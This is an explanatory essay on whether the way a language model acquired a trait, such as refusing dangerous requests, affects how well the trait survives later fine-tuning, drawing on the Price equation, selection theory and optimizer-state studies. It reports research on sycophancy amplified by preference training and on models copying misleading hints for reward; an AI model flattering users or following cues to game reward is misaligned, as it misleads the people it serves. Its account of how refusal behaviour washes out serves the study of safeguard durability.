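# Whether training history predicts how well a model's dispositions survive further training

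## The question and the terms it needs

A disposition, or trait, of a neural network is its tendency to respond in a certain way to a certain kind of input, such as a chatbot's tendency to refuse to help with burglary. Networks acquire traits in training, and they are usually trained more than once. The company behind a chatbot keeps adjusting it, and outside users adapt released models for their own purposes. Any of these later rounds can weaken or erase a trait, even when nobody intended to change it. Researchers disagree about whether the way a model acquired a trait affects how long the trait lasts.

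Suppose two chatbots refuse the same set of dangerous requests 95% of the time. Model A refuses because its training rewarded refusals. Model B's training rewarded a cautious style, full of warnings and advice to consult a professional, and the model learned to refuse as part of that style, though refusal itself was never scored. If a law firm then trains both models on contract summaries, with the same data in the same order, which one will still refuse dangerous requests?

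Model A was trained specifically to refuse, so its refusals may be more likely to survive further training. But model B's refusals are part of a style that affects everything it writes, and a trait with that much support may be harder to remove. Both are guesses until we look at what further training does to a network.

### Weights, loss and further training

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called weights. A large language model has billions of them. Given some text, the formula assigns a probability to each word or word fragment that might come next. To train the model, developers choose a loss, a number that is high when the outputs are far from what they want. In text prediction, the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that came next.

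Gradient descent lowers the loss by many small corrections. At each step a computer works out the gradient, which gives, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. Then it moves each weight a little the other way:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(θₜ; D)

Here θₜ stands for all the weights at step t, L for the loss on the data D, ∇L for the gradient of that loss, and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. With a single weight w and the loss (w − 3)², the slope at w = 0 is −6, so a learning rate of 0.1 moves w to 0.6. The next step moves it to 1.08, and later steps bring it closer to 3. Reinforcement learning also uses gradients to update the weights, but it gets them from rewards. The model writes several answers to a prompt, a scoring rule gives each a reward, and the update makes the better-scoring answers more probable.

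The update rule changes weights to lower the loss on the current data and has no term specific to refusal or caution. Any behaviour that depends on a changed weight may shift too.

Fine-tuning is the same procedure, but it starts from weights that earlier training produced and usually uses a narrower dataset. Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) describe the usual sequence in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*. A developer pretrains a model on a general web corpus, then post-trains it on a smaller dataset to give it a target skill. A downstream user then fine-tunes the result for another purpose. The law firm in the example is the downstream user.

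A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one moment. In the question about durability, "freezing" a model at a checkpoint means fixing the starting point from which training resumes, although engineers also use "frozen" for weights that will never change again. For example, Hofmann and Mäder (2026), in *When does a network's training history predict its future learning*, copied small networks at checkpoints, trained each copy for 100 updates on a new task, and recorded how far its loss fell along the way.

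They also gave each copy a fresh optimizer state. Most training today uses a refinement of gradient descent that stores information from earlier steps. Adam, for instance, keeps running averages of recent gradients and of their squares, and the next step depends on these as well as on the weights. *Stored in Optimizer State, Valued by Later Training* (2026) reports that the optimizer state can hold an influence from earlier data that has no visible effect on the model's outputs at the checkpoint, and that later updates release this influence even though the earlier data are gone. The full training state is therefore everything the next update depends on apart from the data: the weights, the optimizer state and the learning rate schedule.

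### Selection for and selection of

Model A and model B differ in a way that philosophers of biology describe using the distinction between selection *of* and selection *for*. Elliott Sober's 1984 essay *Force and Disposition in Evolutionary Theory* illustrates it with a toy, a closed cylinder containing balls and a stack of discs. Each disc has holes in it, large at the top and smaller further down. Shaking the cylinder sorts the balls by size, with the smallest at the bottom. Balls of the same size also have the same colour, and the smallest are the black ones, so all the black balls end up at the bottom too. There was selection *of* both black balls and small balls, since these are the same balls, but selection *for* smallness only, because their size got them through the holes.

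Sober (2008) explains in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* that selection of a trait means that individuals with the trait have a higher average fitness than those without it, whether or not the trait causes the difference. Selection for a trait means that having the trait causes better survival and reproduction. For example, every animal whose heart pumps blood also has a heart that makes a thumping noise, but Sober (2010) holds in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws* that there was selection only for the pumping. He says an experiment could show this by muffling the noise to see whether the animal does any worse, then stopping the pumping while keeping the noise.

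Luque (2016), in *From Toys to Games*, objects that the toy treats evolutionary selection as a filter, in which balls pass through or stay behind but never multiply, whereas a trait can spread through faster reproduction with nothing eliminated. Training is even less like a sieve, because there is only one network and each update alters it. The comparison works better if the balls stand for the model's possible answers. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, treat each pairing of a prompt with an answer as a member of a population, and a training step as a change in how probable each pairing is. The level of a trait is then its average score over all the pairings, and its change from step to step follows the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology.

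Soubki and colleagues call a trait a hitchhiker if it grows or shrinks as training moves probability between answers, even though the reward function does not explicitly target it. In one of their experiments, a small language model answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a suggestion from "another person", and only correct answers earned reward. When at least half of the suggestions in training were right, the model ended up following almost every wrong suggestion in the tests.

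Sober's criterion might well sort this case differently. If there are four options and the suggestion is right nine times in ten, copying it is a good way to earn reward, so there was arguably selection for copying, even though nobody wrote copying into the reward. The causal sense is more useful for a question about origins. A selected trait is one that training strengthened because of the trait's own effect on loss or reward. A hitchhiking trait, or by-product, is one that training strengthened only because it was tied to something else that lowered the loss or raised the reward. Model B's refusals count as a by-product only if refusing, apart from the cautious tone, earned no reward.

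### Measuring how long a trait lasts

Before anyone can say that a trait has faded, the trait needs a number. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, work with models that researchers have deliberately fine-tuned to show some behaviour, and they define the behaviour's rate as

r(M) = E[ 1{M(x) ∈ Y(x)} ], with x drawn from a fixed set of prompts.

M(x) is the model's output on prompt x, Y(x) is the set of outputs that count as the behaviour, and the expression in braces is 1 if M(x) is in Y(x) and 0 otherwise. The rate is the expected share of prompts on which the behaviour appears. They also measure the rate on prompts that lack the triggering feature, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on dangerous requests.

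Two models can show a behaviour at the same rate and still differ in other ways. Wang and colleagues describe two models that show the same planted behaviour at a rate of about 71%. On other subjects, one converses normally, while the other starts repeating itself.

Durability is how much of a disposition remains after a specified type and amount of further training. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) uses "wash-out" for the removal of an installed behaviour by later harmless training. For skills, rather than habits like refusal, researchers often measure the model's loss instead of a rate. Feng and colleagues compare the loss on the post-training data immediately after post-training with the loss on the same data after the downstream user finishes training.

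The simplest measure is the share retained after N updates. It needs a correction, though, because further training also changes models that never had the trait. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, ran into this. They used four methods to train models to resist misleading hints such as "I believe the answer is B", and then fine-tuned the results for 125 steps on ordinary instruction data. On the smaller of their two models, Gemma-2-2B-it, the methods lost between 19% and 45% of the improvement. That looks like relapse. But the original model, which had no such training, also became more prone to follow hints over the same 125 steps, and once Gupta and colleagues subtracted its increase, none of the losses on Gemma stood out from the variation between training runs. A fair measure is therefore

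share retained = (r_N − b_N) / (r₀ − b₀),

where r₀ and r_N are the trait's rates before and after N updates, and b₀ and b_N are the rates in a comparison model without the trait that goes through the same updates.

Another measure is removal time, the number of updates it takes for the rate to fall to some threshold, say 5%. People use removal time and the share retained interchangeably, but the two can disagree when a trait starts at different strengths. Suppose a trait starts at 80% in one model and 20% in another, and halves every 100 updates in both, with a comparison rate of zero. The share retained is always the same in both models, but the trait takes 400 updates to fall to 5% in the first and 200 in the second. Someone who looked only at removal times would report that the trait was twice as durable in the first model, when the only difference was its starting strength.

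The choice of N matters too, because traits seldom fade at a steady pace. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) follows a trait down a lineage of language models, where each generation is a whole round of training. All of the first model's outputs showed the trait. One generation later the rate was 0.556, and after nine more it was 0.211. So the trait kept 56% of its strength after one generation and 21% after ten, but anyone who began counting at generation one would say that 38% survived. (The first step was also the only one that changed the kind of training data, from text about owls to numbers, which may be why it cost so much.)

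Matching two models on their starting rate, as with models A and B, solves part of this problem, but it works badly when both rates are close to 100%. A model that refuses 99% of the time and one that refuses 99.9% of the time are hard to tell apart with a hundred test prompts. On the log-odds scale, ln(p/(1 − p)), they score 4.6 and 6.9. If further training lowers each score by 4.6, the first model's refusal rate drops to 50% and the second's only to 91%. Gupta and colleagues found that the choice of scale could change a ranking. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the method with the largest corrected loss did not move furthest in log-odds, though the uncertainty around that loss included zero.

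"Removal" is also ambiguous, because a model can stop showing a behaviour while keeping the internal representation behind it. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small models on an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only half of its rules. The models soon stopped producing the deleted rules, but their internal representations of those rules stayed nearly intact for orders of magnitude longer, and they could still interpret the rules in a text. The time to suppress the behaviour grew with the inverse of the learning rate, and the time to lose the representation grew with the inverse of its square, so a count of updates means little without the learning rate. A behaviour whose measured rate has fallen to zero can still return. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026), mathematical ability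 that seemed lost came back after brief training on chat responses from non-mathematical sources.

### Three questions that look like one

Whether origin "matters" to durability can mean at least three things, and an answer to one of them does not settle the others.

Suppose two training runs reach exactly the same training state by different routes and then receive the same data. The causal question is whether the trait could fade faster in one than in the other. If it could not, the state screens off the history, meaning that once the state is known, the history gives no more information about what follows. Comparing models A and B does not test this. They behave alike on one set of requests, but their weights almost certainly differ, and if the trait lasts longer in A, that difference could account for all of it.

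Nobody can tell how long a refusal habit will last by inspecting a model's billions of weights, so a record of how the model was trained might improve the prediction even if the weights determine the outcome. How much the record helps depends on what else the forecaster has measured, and can change as tools for examining weights improve.

Training history may also explain why a disposition lasted. If model A's refusals held up, its developers might say that they rewarded refusal across thousands of differently worded requests, which spread the habit across many weights. That could be a good explanation even if the answer to the causal question is no, because it describes how the durable state came about. It would also be compatible with a by-product lasting just as long, if some other history had produced weights that protected it equally well.

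One answer is that a trait's origin does not matter. Gradient descent computes each update from the training state and the incoming data, with no separate term for why a trait is there. On this view, the past affects the trait's future only through the current training state. That future depends on the shape of the loss around the checkpoint, the weights the trait shares with other behaviours, and the direction in which the new objective pushes. A result from Hofmann and Mäder fits this view. They tried to predict how their copied networks would respond to the new task, and adding a compact summary of the training history to measurements of the current checkpoint increased the prediction error by about 21%. However, they had only six histories to test on and could have detected only a large benefit.

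The opposite answer is that how a model learned something affects how well it keeps it. Feng and colleagues trained language models on music data until they reached nearly the same loss, then fine-tuned them all on chemistry. The models whose pretraining had included some of the music data forgot less of it. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* compares how well a behaviour survives the same harmless training in two released versions of Qwen3-32B. The behaviour held up better in the version that had gone through an extra stage of training before its alignment fine-tuning.

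The two camps control for different things. Feng and colleagues matched their models on a single number, the loss. Hofmann and Mäder gave their baseline 748 measurements of each checkpoint, including the effect of one trial update. Neither experiment compared models with identical weights.

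## Telling selected traits from hitchhiking traits in training

Natural selection requires a population to vary and organisms to pass some of that variation on to their descendants, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection*. A chatbot's network has no descendants, but its answers vary because it gives every possible reply a probability and draws one. The same request can therefore get a refusal on one try and help on the next, and reinforcement learning acts on this variation.

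*Price's equation made clear* (Gardner, 2020) breaks selection down into a unit, an arena (the set of all units), a character that varies among the units, and a target (the kind of success that may be associated with the character). For Soubki and colleagues, the unit is a prompt paired with an answer, the character is the trait, and the target is the growth in that pair's probability.

Sober's causal notion also applies to training. A researcher can take a refusal that the model wrote during training, rewrite it as a helpful answer in the same tone, and score both. If the helpful version scores lower, refusing was earning reward. If the scores are equal, refusals must have spread for some other reason.

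### The Price equation for a trait

Let Prₜ(x, a) be the probability of prompt x with answer a at training step t, and let sₜ(x, a) be the trait score of that pair, say 1 for a refusal and 0 for anything else. The trait level Tₜ is the average score, weighted by these probabilities. Soubki and colleagues then define

ωₜ(x, a) = Prₜ₊₁(x, a) / Prₜ(x, a),

so that ω = 1.2 means that the update made this answer 20% more probable. The average of ω under the old probabilities is 1, because the new probabilities also sum to one. (This assumes that no answer goes from impossible to possible in a single step.)

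The new trait level is the average of the new scores under the new probabilities, which equals E[ωₜ sₜ₊₁] under the old ones. If we write sₜ₊₁ as sₜ + Δsₜ, the change in the trait level is

ΔTₜ = E[ωₜ sₜ] − E[sₜ] + E[ωₜ Δsₜ].

Since E[ωₜ] = 1, the first two terms together are a covariance, and the result is the Price equation:

ΔTₜ = Cov(ωₜ, sₜ) + E[ωₜ Δsₜ].

The covariance, which is the selection term, is positive when answers with the trait gained more probability than answers without it. Suppose that model B, the chatbot whose training rewarded a cautious style, answers a dangerous request with a cautious refusal 40% of the time, a blunt refusal 10%, cautious help 10% and blunt help 40%. One update multiplies the probability of every cautious answer by 1.2 and of every blunt answer by 0.8. Cautious refusals rise to 48% and blunt refusals fall to 8%, so total refusals rise from 50% to 56%.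 The covariance is 0.56 − 0.50 = 0.06, which accounts for the whole change.

Gardner also writes the selection term as a slope multiplied by the variance of the trait. If every answer has the trait, or none does, the variance is zero and selection cannot change how common the trait is.

The second term, E[ωₜ Δsₜ], is the transmission term, which covers changes in the score of the same answer between checkpoints. It is zero for traits we can read off the text, such as whether an answer is a refusal, because the score depends only on the text. It matters for traits inside the network, such as how strongly a certain pattern of activity appears while the network processes a text, because an update can change that measurement even when the text is the same.

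### A simulation and two experiments

Soubki and colleagues first used a table of probabilities instead of a network, with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. Every answer had a hidden quality, which alone determined its chance of earning reward. They then assigned a trait to some answers so that it correlated positively, negatively or not at all with quality. They trained the table for 2,000 updates with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that draws several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The trait became more common when it correlated positively with quality and less common when it correlated negatively. This is hitchhiking in Sober's sense too, because the trait had no effect on reward.

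The curve from the Price equation had to match the measured curve, and it did, because with fixed trait scores E[ωₜ s] is just another way of writing the next trait level. The equation is an identity, so it also holds in a language model. An experiment with a language model can instead test whether a limited sample of answers gives a good estimate of the covariance.

Soubki and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct in their experiment with arithmetic questions and suggested answers. Each question had four options. Depending on the condition, the suggestions in training were right 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90% of the time, or there were no suggestions. To measure hint-following, they asked the model 512 questions twice, each time with a different wrong suggestion. They recorded how much more often it chose a wrong option when the prompt suggested that option than when the prompt suggested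 the other one. The score is 0 for a model that ignores suggestions and 1 for one that always copies them.

Hint-following took over when at least half of the suggestions were right, and was near zero after 100 updates in the other conditions. To estimate the covariance, Soubki and colleagues sampled answers from each checkpoint and calculated how probable the next checkpoint made those same answers. In every condition, the sum of these estimates over the run was within 0.033 of the change they measured separately.

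In their other experiment, Soubki and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-2B-Base on school word problems, rewarding only correct answers, and tracked the activity of a middle layer with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that redescribes the layer's activity as a long list of features, here 32,768, with only a few active at a time. They followed the five features that correlated most strongly with correct solutions, the five that correlated most strongly with wrong ones, and five that correlated with neither. At first they trained only the layers after the one they were measuring, which kept the transmission term at zero. Over 20 updates, the features linked to correct solutions generally rose and those linked to wrong ones generally fell. For these ten features, the estimated and measured changes correlated at 0.98.

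Training every layer made transmission large for some features. Its average size was 55% of the average observed change among the five features associated with correct solutions, and 2% among the five associated with wrong ones. One feature in the first group became less active over the first three updates even though selection favoured it. In one run, selection added about 0.10 to its average activity and transmission took away about 0.14. Anyone who measured only the total change would have concluded that training was selecting against the feature.

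### Untargeted traits that earn reward

Hint-following is a hitchhiking trait under Soubki and colleagues' definition, because their scoring rule doesn't depend on the suggestion. Copying the suggestion may still earn reward, depending on how often the suggestions are right.

Suppose the model cannot do the sums and picks each of the four options equally often. Its average reward is 0.25. When the suggestion is right, an answer that copies it earns 1, which is 0.75 above the average. When the suggestion is wrong, copying earns 0, which is 0.25 below. If suggestions are right with probability p, copying beats the average by

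0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

That is +0.25 when half the suggestions are right, zero when a quarter are, and −0.15 when a tenth are. In the experiment, hint-following likewise took over at 50% and did not appear at 25%. A model that could do some of the sums would need more accurate suggestions for copying to help. Qwen2.5-0.5B had to answer within 16 tokens (words or word fragments), which leaves little room to work through a sum.

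Copying therefore raised the reward by changing which letter the model chose. By Sober's definition, copying was selected for in the three conditions where it spread. The broader definition is still useful for showing developers that unwanted behaviour can grow under a correct scoring rule. But it groups copying with the simulated trait, which never affected reward, and a comparison of origins has to separate the two.

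The example that opens their paper has the same problem. Male long-tailed widowbirds have tail feathers about half a metre long, and Soubki and colleagues present tail length as a trait that correlates with reproductive success without causing it. They cite a 1982 experiment in which Malte Andersson shortened some males' tails and lengthened others'. According to Stanford University's *Sexual Selection*, the males' mating success did not differ significantly before the experiment, but afterwards those with lengthened tails gained the most new nests. Because the experiment changed only the tails, this result is evidence of selection for long tails.

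### Cutting the link between trait and reward

The covariance can be the same whether a trait was selected or hitchhiked. In the four-answer example, rewarding caution raised refusals from 50% to 56%. Suppose the update had instead rewarded refusal itself, multiplying the probability of every refusal by 1.12 and of every helpful answer by 0.88. Refusals would again rise to 56%, with the same covariance of 0.06. *Causal attribution by the chain rule* (Frank, 2026) argues that a whole family of such equations only describes a change until someone adds assumptions about what would have happened otherwise.

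A second training run can show whether a trait still rises when it doesn't affect the score. The experimenter removes the trait's effect on the score but keeps the starting model, the prompts and the rest of the scoring rule. For refusals, this means giving a refusal and a helpful answer the same score whenever their tone is the same. Refusals then still rise to 56% if the original rule rewarded caution, but stay at 50% if it rewarded refusal. A trait that stops rising after this change was selected, while one that keeps rising was probably a by-product.

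Geneticists do something similar with genes that always occur together. As Sober describes it, they disable one gene, then the other, then both, and compare the results. A developer who suspected that both caution and refusal were earning reward could use the same design.

The 25% condition in the arithmetic experiment comes close to this test. It used the same questions, answer options and question order as the other conditions, but its suggestions carried no information about the right answer, so copying them did not change the average reward. Hint-following did not spread in this condition, which supports the view that training selected for it in the conditions where it did spread. The sparse autoencoder experiment had no comparable condition. A feature that is more active in correct solutions might help the model calculate, or it might just accompany careful working. Switching the feature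 off while the model writes and checking whether it gets fewer answers right would help to distinguish these possibilities.

A trait can also grow stronger when reward is unrelated to it. *Checking the Checkers* describes how training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards improved its accuracy on a set of mathematics problems by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Models from two other families improved little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause. The algorithm's limits on large updates may amplify habits the model already has, the model may have seen the problems before, or stronger models may gain from random rewards in general. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) adds that two OLMo-2 checkpoints changed differently when trained on the same answers with the same random rewards, so luck in which answers got rewarded cannot be the whole explanation.

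A trait that keeps rising after the cut may therefore owe nothing to reward of any kind. Adding a run with random rewards helps to rule this out:

| Why the trait rose | Original reward | Trait's own effect on reward removed | Random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| It was selected | Rises | Does not rise | Does not rise |
| It hitchhiked on something that earned reward | Rises | Rises | Does not rise |
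| The update procedure favoured it regardless of reward | Rises | Rises | Rises |

Comparing a trained model with one given random rewards is not enough to tell whether a trait was selected or hitchhiked. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-7B wrote less code in its reasoning about logic puzzles after training that rewarded correct answers, while random rewards had no significant effect on its use of code. Something about rewarding correctness drove the decline. But random rewards remove the link between reward and every trait at once, so using code may have lowered the model's score, or it may have declined because reasoning in ordinary language went with some other habit that scored better.

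Soubki and colleagues suggest holding back an unwanted trait by subtracting a multiple of its score from the reward. This also can't replace cutting the link as a test, because a large enough penalty would hold back a selected trait and a by-product alike.

Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini argued that when two traits always occur together, there cannot be selection for just one of them. Sober replied that which trait causes success is an ordinary causal question. In training, the scoring rule settles that question. Suppose a model's answers were all either cautious refusals or blunt help. A rule that rewards caution and a rule that rewards refusal would then give every answer the same score, and two runs with the same random draws, one under each rule, would end with identical weights. An experimenter could still distinguish the rules by writing a blunt refusal by hand, which only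 the refusal rule would reward. Refusal would therefore be a selected trait in one model and a by-product in the other, even though the models had the same weights.

### Mixed and changing origins

Real training often rewards a trait and its companions together. Sycophancy, the tendency to go along with a user's mistaken beliefs, is a good example. Chatbot developers commonly ask people to compare pairs of answers, fit a reward model that predicts their preferences, and train the chatbot to score well on it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show that when this training pushes only weakly, the change in sycophancy is approximately

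β Cov(A, r),

where A is 1 if an answer endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it does not, r is the reward, and β is the strength of the push. The ω of the Price equation covers any change in probability, whatever caused it, while this formula ties the change to reward. Sycophancy grows if agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones.

To see how often reward models favor sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user for each of many prompts, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. Sampling more answers and keeping the highest-scoring one made sycophancy more common on those prompts and rarer on the rest.

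They offer two explanations of why people might prefer agreement. Raters may like an answer that supports the user, even when they do not share the user's belief. In that case training rewards agreement itself and so selects for it. Or raters may prefer answers that match their own beliefs. When a rater happens to share the user's mistake, the chatbot is rewarded for agreeing with the rater, and agreement with the user is a by-product. Both explanations could be true of one dataset, which would make sycophancy partly selected and partly hitchhiking.

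Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy is worse when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answers. If someone else rated the answers, the link between the user's beliefs and the rater's would weaken, so any drop in sycophancy would give a rough minimum for how much of it was a by-product. The drop would understate the full amount, because some mistakes are so common that an independent rater would often make them too.

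The reason a model has a trait can also change over time. Biologists call it exaptation when a trait that evolved for one use, or for none, later acquires another. *Quantifying exaptation in scientific evolution* (2020) gives feathers as a standard example; they probably kept animals warm before any of them could fly. Something similar could happen to model B if its developers noticed that the cautious style produces refusals, decided that they liked this, and started rewarding refusal directly. Conversely, a trait that developers once rewarded could persist after they stop rewarding it.

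In Sober's account, whether a trait is an adaptation depends on why it evolved, not on how it is later used. For a model with several rounds of training, it makes more sense to ask what caused each increase in a trait than to give the trait one label. If a refusal rate rose from 5% to 65% while training rewarded only caution, and then to 95% when training rewarded refusal directly, the first 60 percentage points were a by-product and the last 30 were selected. This division may be too simple, since the second round could have rebuilt the mechanism behind all of the refusals.

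### Patterns behind the behaviour

The traits discussed so far have mostly been properties of answers. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris instead model selection as acting on patterns of computation inside the network, such as a goal or a rule of thumb. In their model, a pattern gains influence when training reinforces the behaviour it causes.

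This helps explain why training can select for a behaviour without determining what causes it. In the arithmetic experiment, a pattern of copying any suggested letter, trying to please the person suggesting it, or estimating how reliable suggestions were would have gained influence, as long as it led to the same letters. Reward cannot separate such patterns until they lead to different answers. Which one grows most also depends on the starting network and on how easily gradient descent can strengthen each pattern. A pattern that has no effect on the rewarded behaviour may also hitchhike if it shares weights with a successful one.

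Neither approach predicts how long a trait will last. Soubki and colleagues describe the Price equation as a way of accounting for changes between checkpoints, not forecasting them. Calculating ω requires the probabilities after the update, so the next checkpoint must already exist. Predicting a whole training run would require further assumptions about how the probabilities and trait scores evolve together.

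Early trends are a poor substitute for those assumptions. In the experiment that trained only the later layers, the features levelled off after three to five updates while the model's accuracy kept improving, so extending the first few changes in a straight line would have given badly wrong predictions. When a law firm starts training a chatbot on contract summaries, even a complete record of the covariances from its earlier training will not include the covariance in the new training.

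## The argument that the present state makes history irrelevant

The view that a trait's origin does not affect how long the trait lasts rests on a short argument:

1. Each update is a function of the current training state and the incoming data.
2. Two models that start in the same training state and receive the same further training therefore end up the same.
3. The origin of a trait is not a further input to the update.

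If this is right, the training state and the further training together screen off the origin. Write S₀ for the training state at the checkpoint, X for the further training, H for the history that gave the model its trait, and r_N for the trait's rate after N updates. Then

P(r_N | S₀, X, H) = P(r_N | S₀, X).

Training usually involves chance, for example in the order of the examples. We can count the random draws as part of X. If we don't, the two models still have the same probability of each outcome. Some hardware also adds numbers in a varying order, which changes the rounding and can make two runs from the same state diverge. These rounding errors are unrelated to why a trait arose, and researchers can remove them. Sweeney (2026), in *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise*, made training reproducible to the last bit and ran it repeatedly from one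 saved state, so only the order of the data could make the results differ.

### Two identical sets of weights

A random number generator could produce a file with exactly the same weights as a chatbot that a company spent months training. For a model with a billion weights of 16 bits each, the chance of this is one in 2 to the power of 16 billion. The random file would have no training history, so its refusals would not have been favoured by any reward or have arisen as a side effect of rewarding something else.

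Now the law firm trains both files on the same contract summaries in the same order, starting each with a blank optimizer. Both files give the same gradient at the first update, so both move to the same new weights. The same happens at every later update, so their refusal rates stay equal throughout. The company's model therefore gets no extra protection from its months of training, because any such protection would have to make the two calculations differ at some update.

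Months of training that favours a trait may entrench it more deeply, but any such entrenchment consists of something about the weights, such as how many of them support the trait. The random file has the same weights, so the trait is just as entrenched there.

Training on the contract summaries would also weaken refusals at the same rate in the two models described earlier, which end up with identical weights even though one was trained under a rule that rewards caution and the other under a rule that rewards refusal.

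### A difference hidden in the optimizer

The thought experiment gave both files a blank optimizer. A company that pauses its own training run and continues it later may restore the optimizer's running averages as well, and these can differ between models with the same weights. Take an optimizer with one weight w and one running average m of the gradient g:

m ← 0.9m + 0.1g, then w ← w − 0.1m.

Suppose two copies have the same weight, but the average m is +1 in the first and −1 in the second, and every later gradient is zero. The first update moves the first copy's weight down by 0.09 and the second's up by 0.09. The averages shrink by a tenth with each update, and the weights keep drifting until each has moved 0.9. They end up 1.8 apart, with none of the gap coming from the new data.

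In *Stored in Optimizer State, Valued by Later Training*, Qinyang Xu writes the full training state as S = (w, m, v, τ), where w is the weights, m and v are Adam's first and second moments (running averages of the gradients and squared gradients), and τ is bookkeeping such as the step counter and the schedule.

Xu studied subliminal transfer, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs that have no visible connection to the trait. In the main experiments, the "teacher" was a version of Qwen2.5-0.5B with a bias towards owls, and it produced only numbers. One copy of a student model trained on these numbers for a few updates, while another trained on numbers from the unbiased model. Both copies then continued training on the same data, which contained no numbers from the owl teacher.

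To find out where the owl influence was at the moment of the switch, Xu copied parts of one training state into the other. Moving only the owl copy's m into the neutral copy initially left the weights, internal activity and outputs unchanged, but later updates pushed the weights away from where the neutral copy would have gone. In a repeat with Llama-3.2-1B, the distance was 0.061 after one update and 0.196 after four. Moving w and m together reproduced nearly all of the later difference between the two copies. Neither was enough alone, and moving v alone did almost nothing. Moving both w and m worked best in all 15 main runs, which covered five traits.

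This refutes the argument if "state" means only the weights, but not if it includes the optimizer's state. Xu also used the update equations to calculate how the difference between the copies should develop. On Qwen, the squared error was less than a millionth of the squared difference when the calculation tracked the weights w and the optimizer's m and v, but 15% of it when the calculation tracked only the weights.

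### The same stored difference can help or harm a trait

The stored difference's effect on the preference for owls depended on the training that followed. In another experiment, Xu gave the student eight updates of either owl numbers or neutral numbers, then continued training each version in three different ways for eight more updates. Xu measured how much the owl numbers, compared with the neutral numbers, changed the log-probability of the owl answer relative to a reference answer. Averaged over seven runs, the change was −0.658 after one continuation, +0.008 after another and +0.658 after the third. This means the owl numbers nearly halved the odds of the owl answer after the first continuation and nearly doubled them after the third.

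For small differences, the effect under a continuation R is approximately

Δ_R ≈ p_R · A.

A lists the differences between the two training states at the switch, and p_R lists how much the final measurement would change per unit of each difference if training then followed R. Suppose the state had only two components and A = (0.2, −0.1). With this same history, a continuation with p = (3, 1) gives an effect of (3)(0.2) + (1)(−0.1) = +0.5, one with p = (−3, −1) gives −0.5, and one with p = (1, 2) gives zero.

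Zero effect on behaviour therefore doesn't mean the influence has gone. On Llama-3.2-1B, the two versions' weights ended up almost equally far apart under all three continuations (1.513, 1.507 and 1.513), while the effects on behaviour were −0.131, −0.017 and +0.090.

Xu had built these continuations to push the weights in chosen directions, so their opposite results are not very surprising. A second test used ordinary training data in random schedules, six for each of seven runs. The formula correctly predicted the sign of the average effect in all 42 cases, 29 positive and 13 negative. On Llama it was right in 51 of 54 cases, including all 21 in which the effect clearly differed from zero. The formula needed the whole continuation to do this. When the calculation covered only the first four of the eight updates, it did worse than at least one of three simple alternatives in every run.

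If refusals behave like the preference for owls, then the same training history could help them last through one kind of further training and make them fade faster in another. But the language models in these experiments had only 135 million to 1.1 billion parameters, and the main tests of behaviour followed them for 8 to 16 updates. The effects also varied a lot between traits and models, and in TinyLlama the effect on behaviour had no stable sign. The experiments show that an optimizer can carry an influence forward after its source stops, but not whether such an influence would matter to a refusal habit after thousands of updates.

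### When the second moment matters

In these experiments, v hardly mattered, probably because the two copies differed so briefly. With a decay rate of 0.999, four updates replace only about 0.4% of v. *Delayed Optimizer-State Transport Shapes Short-Horizon Training Decisions* (2026) makes a similar point about an eight-update window, in which much of the first moment fades but little of the second does.

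When two histories differ for longer, v can matter a lot. Takahashi (2026), in *Matched Specialization, Different Adaptation*, trained small networks to compress two signals into two numbers and then reconstruct both. One group received a cleaner version of one signal. The other group received clean versions of both equally often, but its loss weighted errors on the favoured signal four times as heavily. After 500 updates, both groups reconstructed the favoured signal better, by almost the same margin.

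Takahashi then gave both groups ten updates that favoured the other signal. In the group with the cleaner input, 67.5% of the networks switched to reconstructing that signal better, while none did in the group with the weighted errors. On a scale where −1 and 1 mean complete specialization in one signal or the other, the first group moved 0.195 further. A blank optimizer reduced this gap to 0.010. In a separate set of runs, exchanging v between the groups changed the gap from +0.197 to −0.127, so the group with the weighted errors became easier to change.

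The training history probably affected the new training through v. In the group with the cleaner input, the gradients for the two signals mostly pointed in opposite directions and cancelled out in the shared part of the network, which kept v small there. Adam divides each step by the square root of v, so these networks took larger steps when the new training began.

The groups' weights also differed, which had a smaller, slower effect. With a blank optimizer, the gap grew from 0.010 after ten updates to 0.027 after fifty. By update 500 it had shrunk towards zero, with or without the old optimizer memory. A durability test could therefore have shown a large effect of history, a small one or none, depending on whether the optimizer kept its memory and how many updates were run.

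### Other parts of the training state

Training stores information about its past in several places besides the optimizer, which Sevetlidis and Pavlidis survey in *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (2026). The data pipeline records its position in the shuffled order, and some pipelines also keep scores that determine which examples appear more often. Networks with batch normalization, which rescales internal activity, store running averages of that activity. Some training methods keep a queue of the network's earlier outputs to compare with new ones. Others use a teacher, often a slowly changing average of the network's own past weights, to supply targets.

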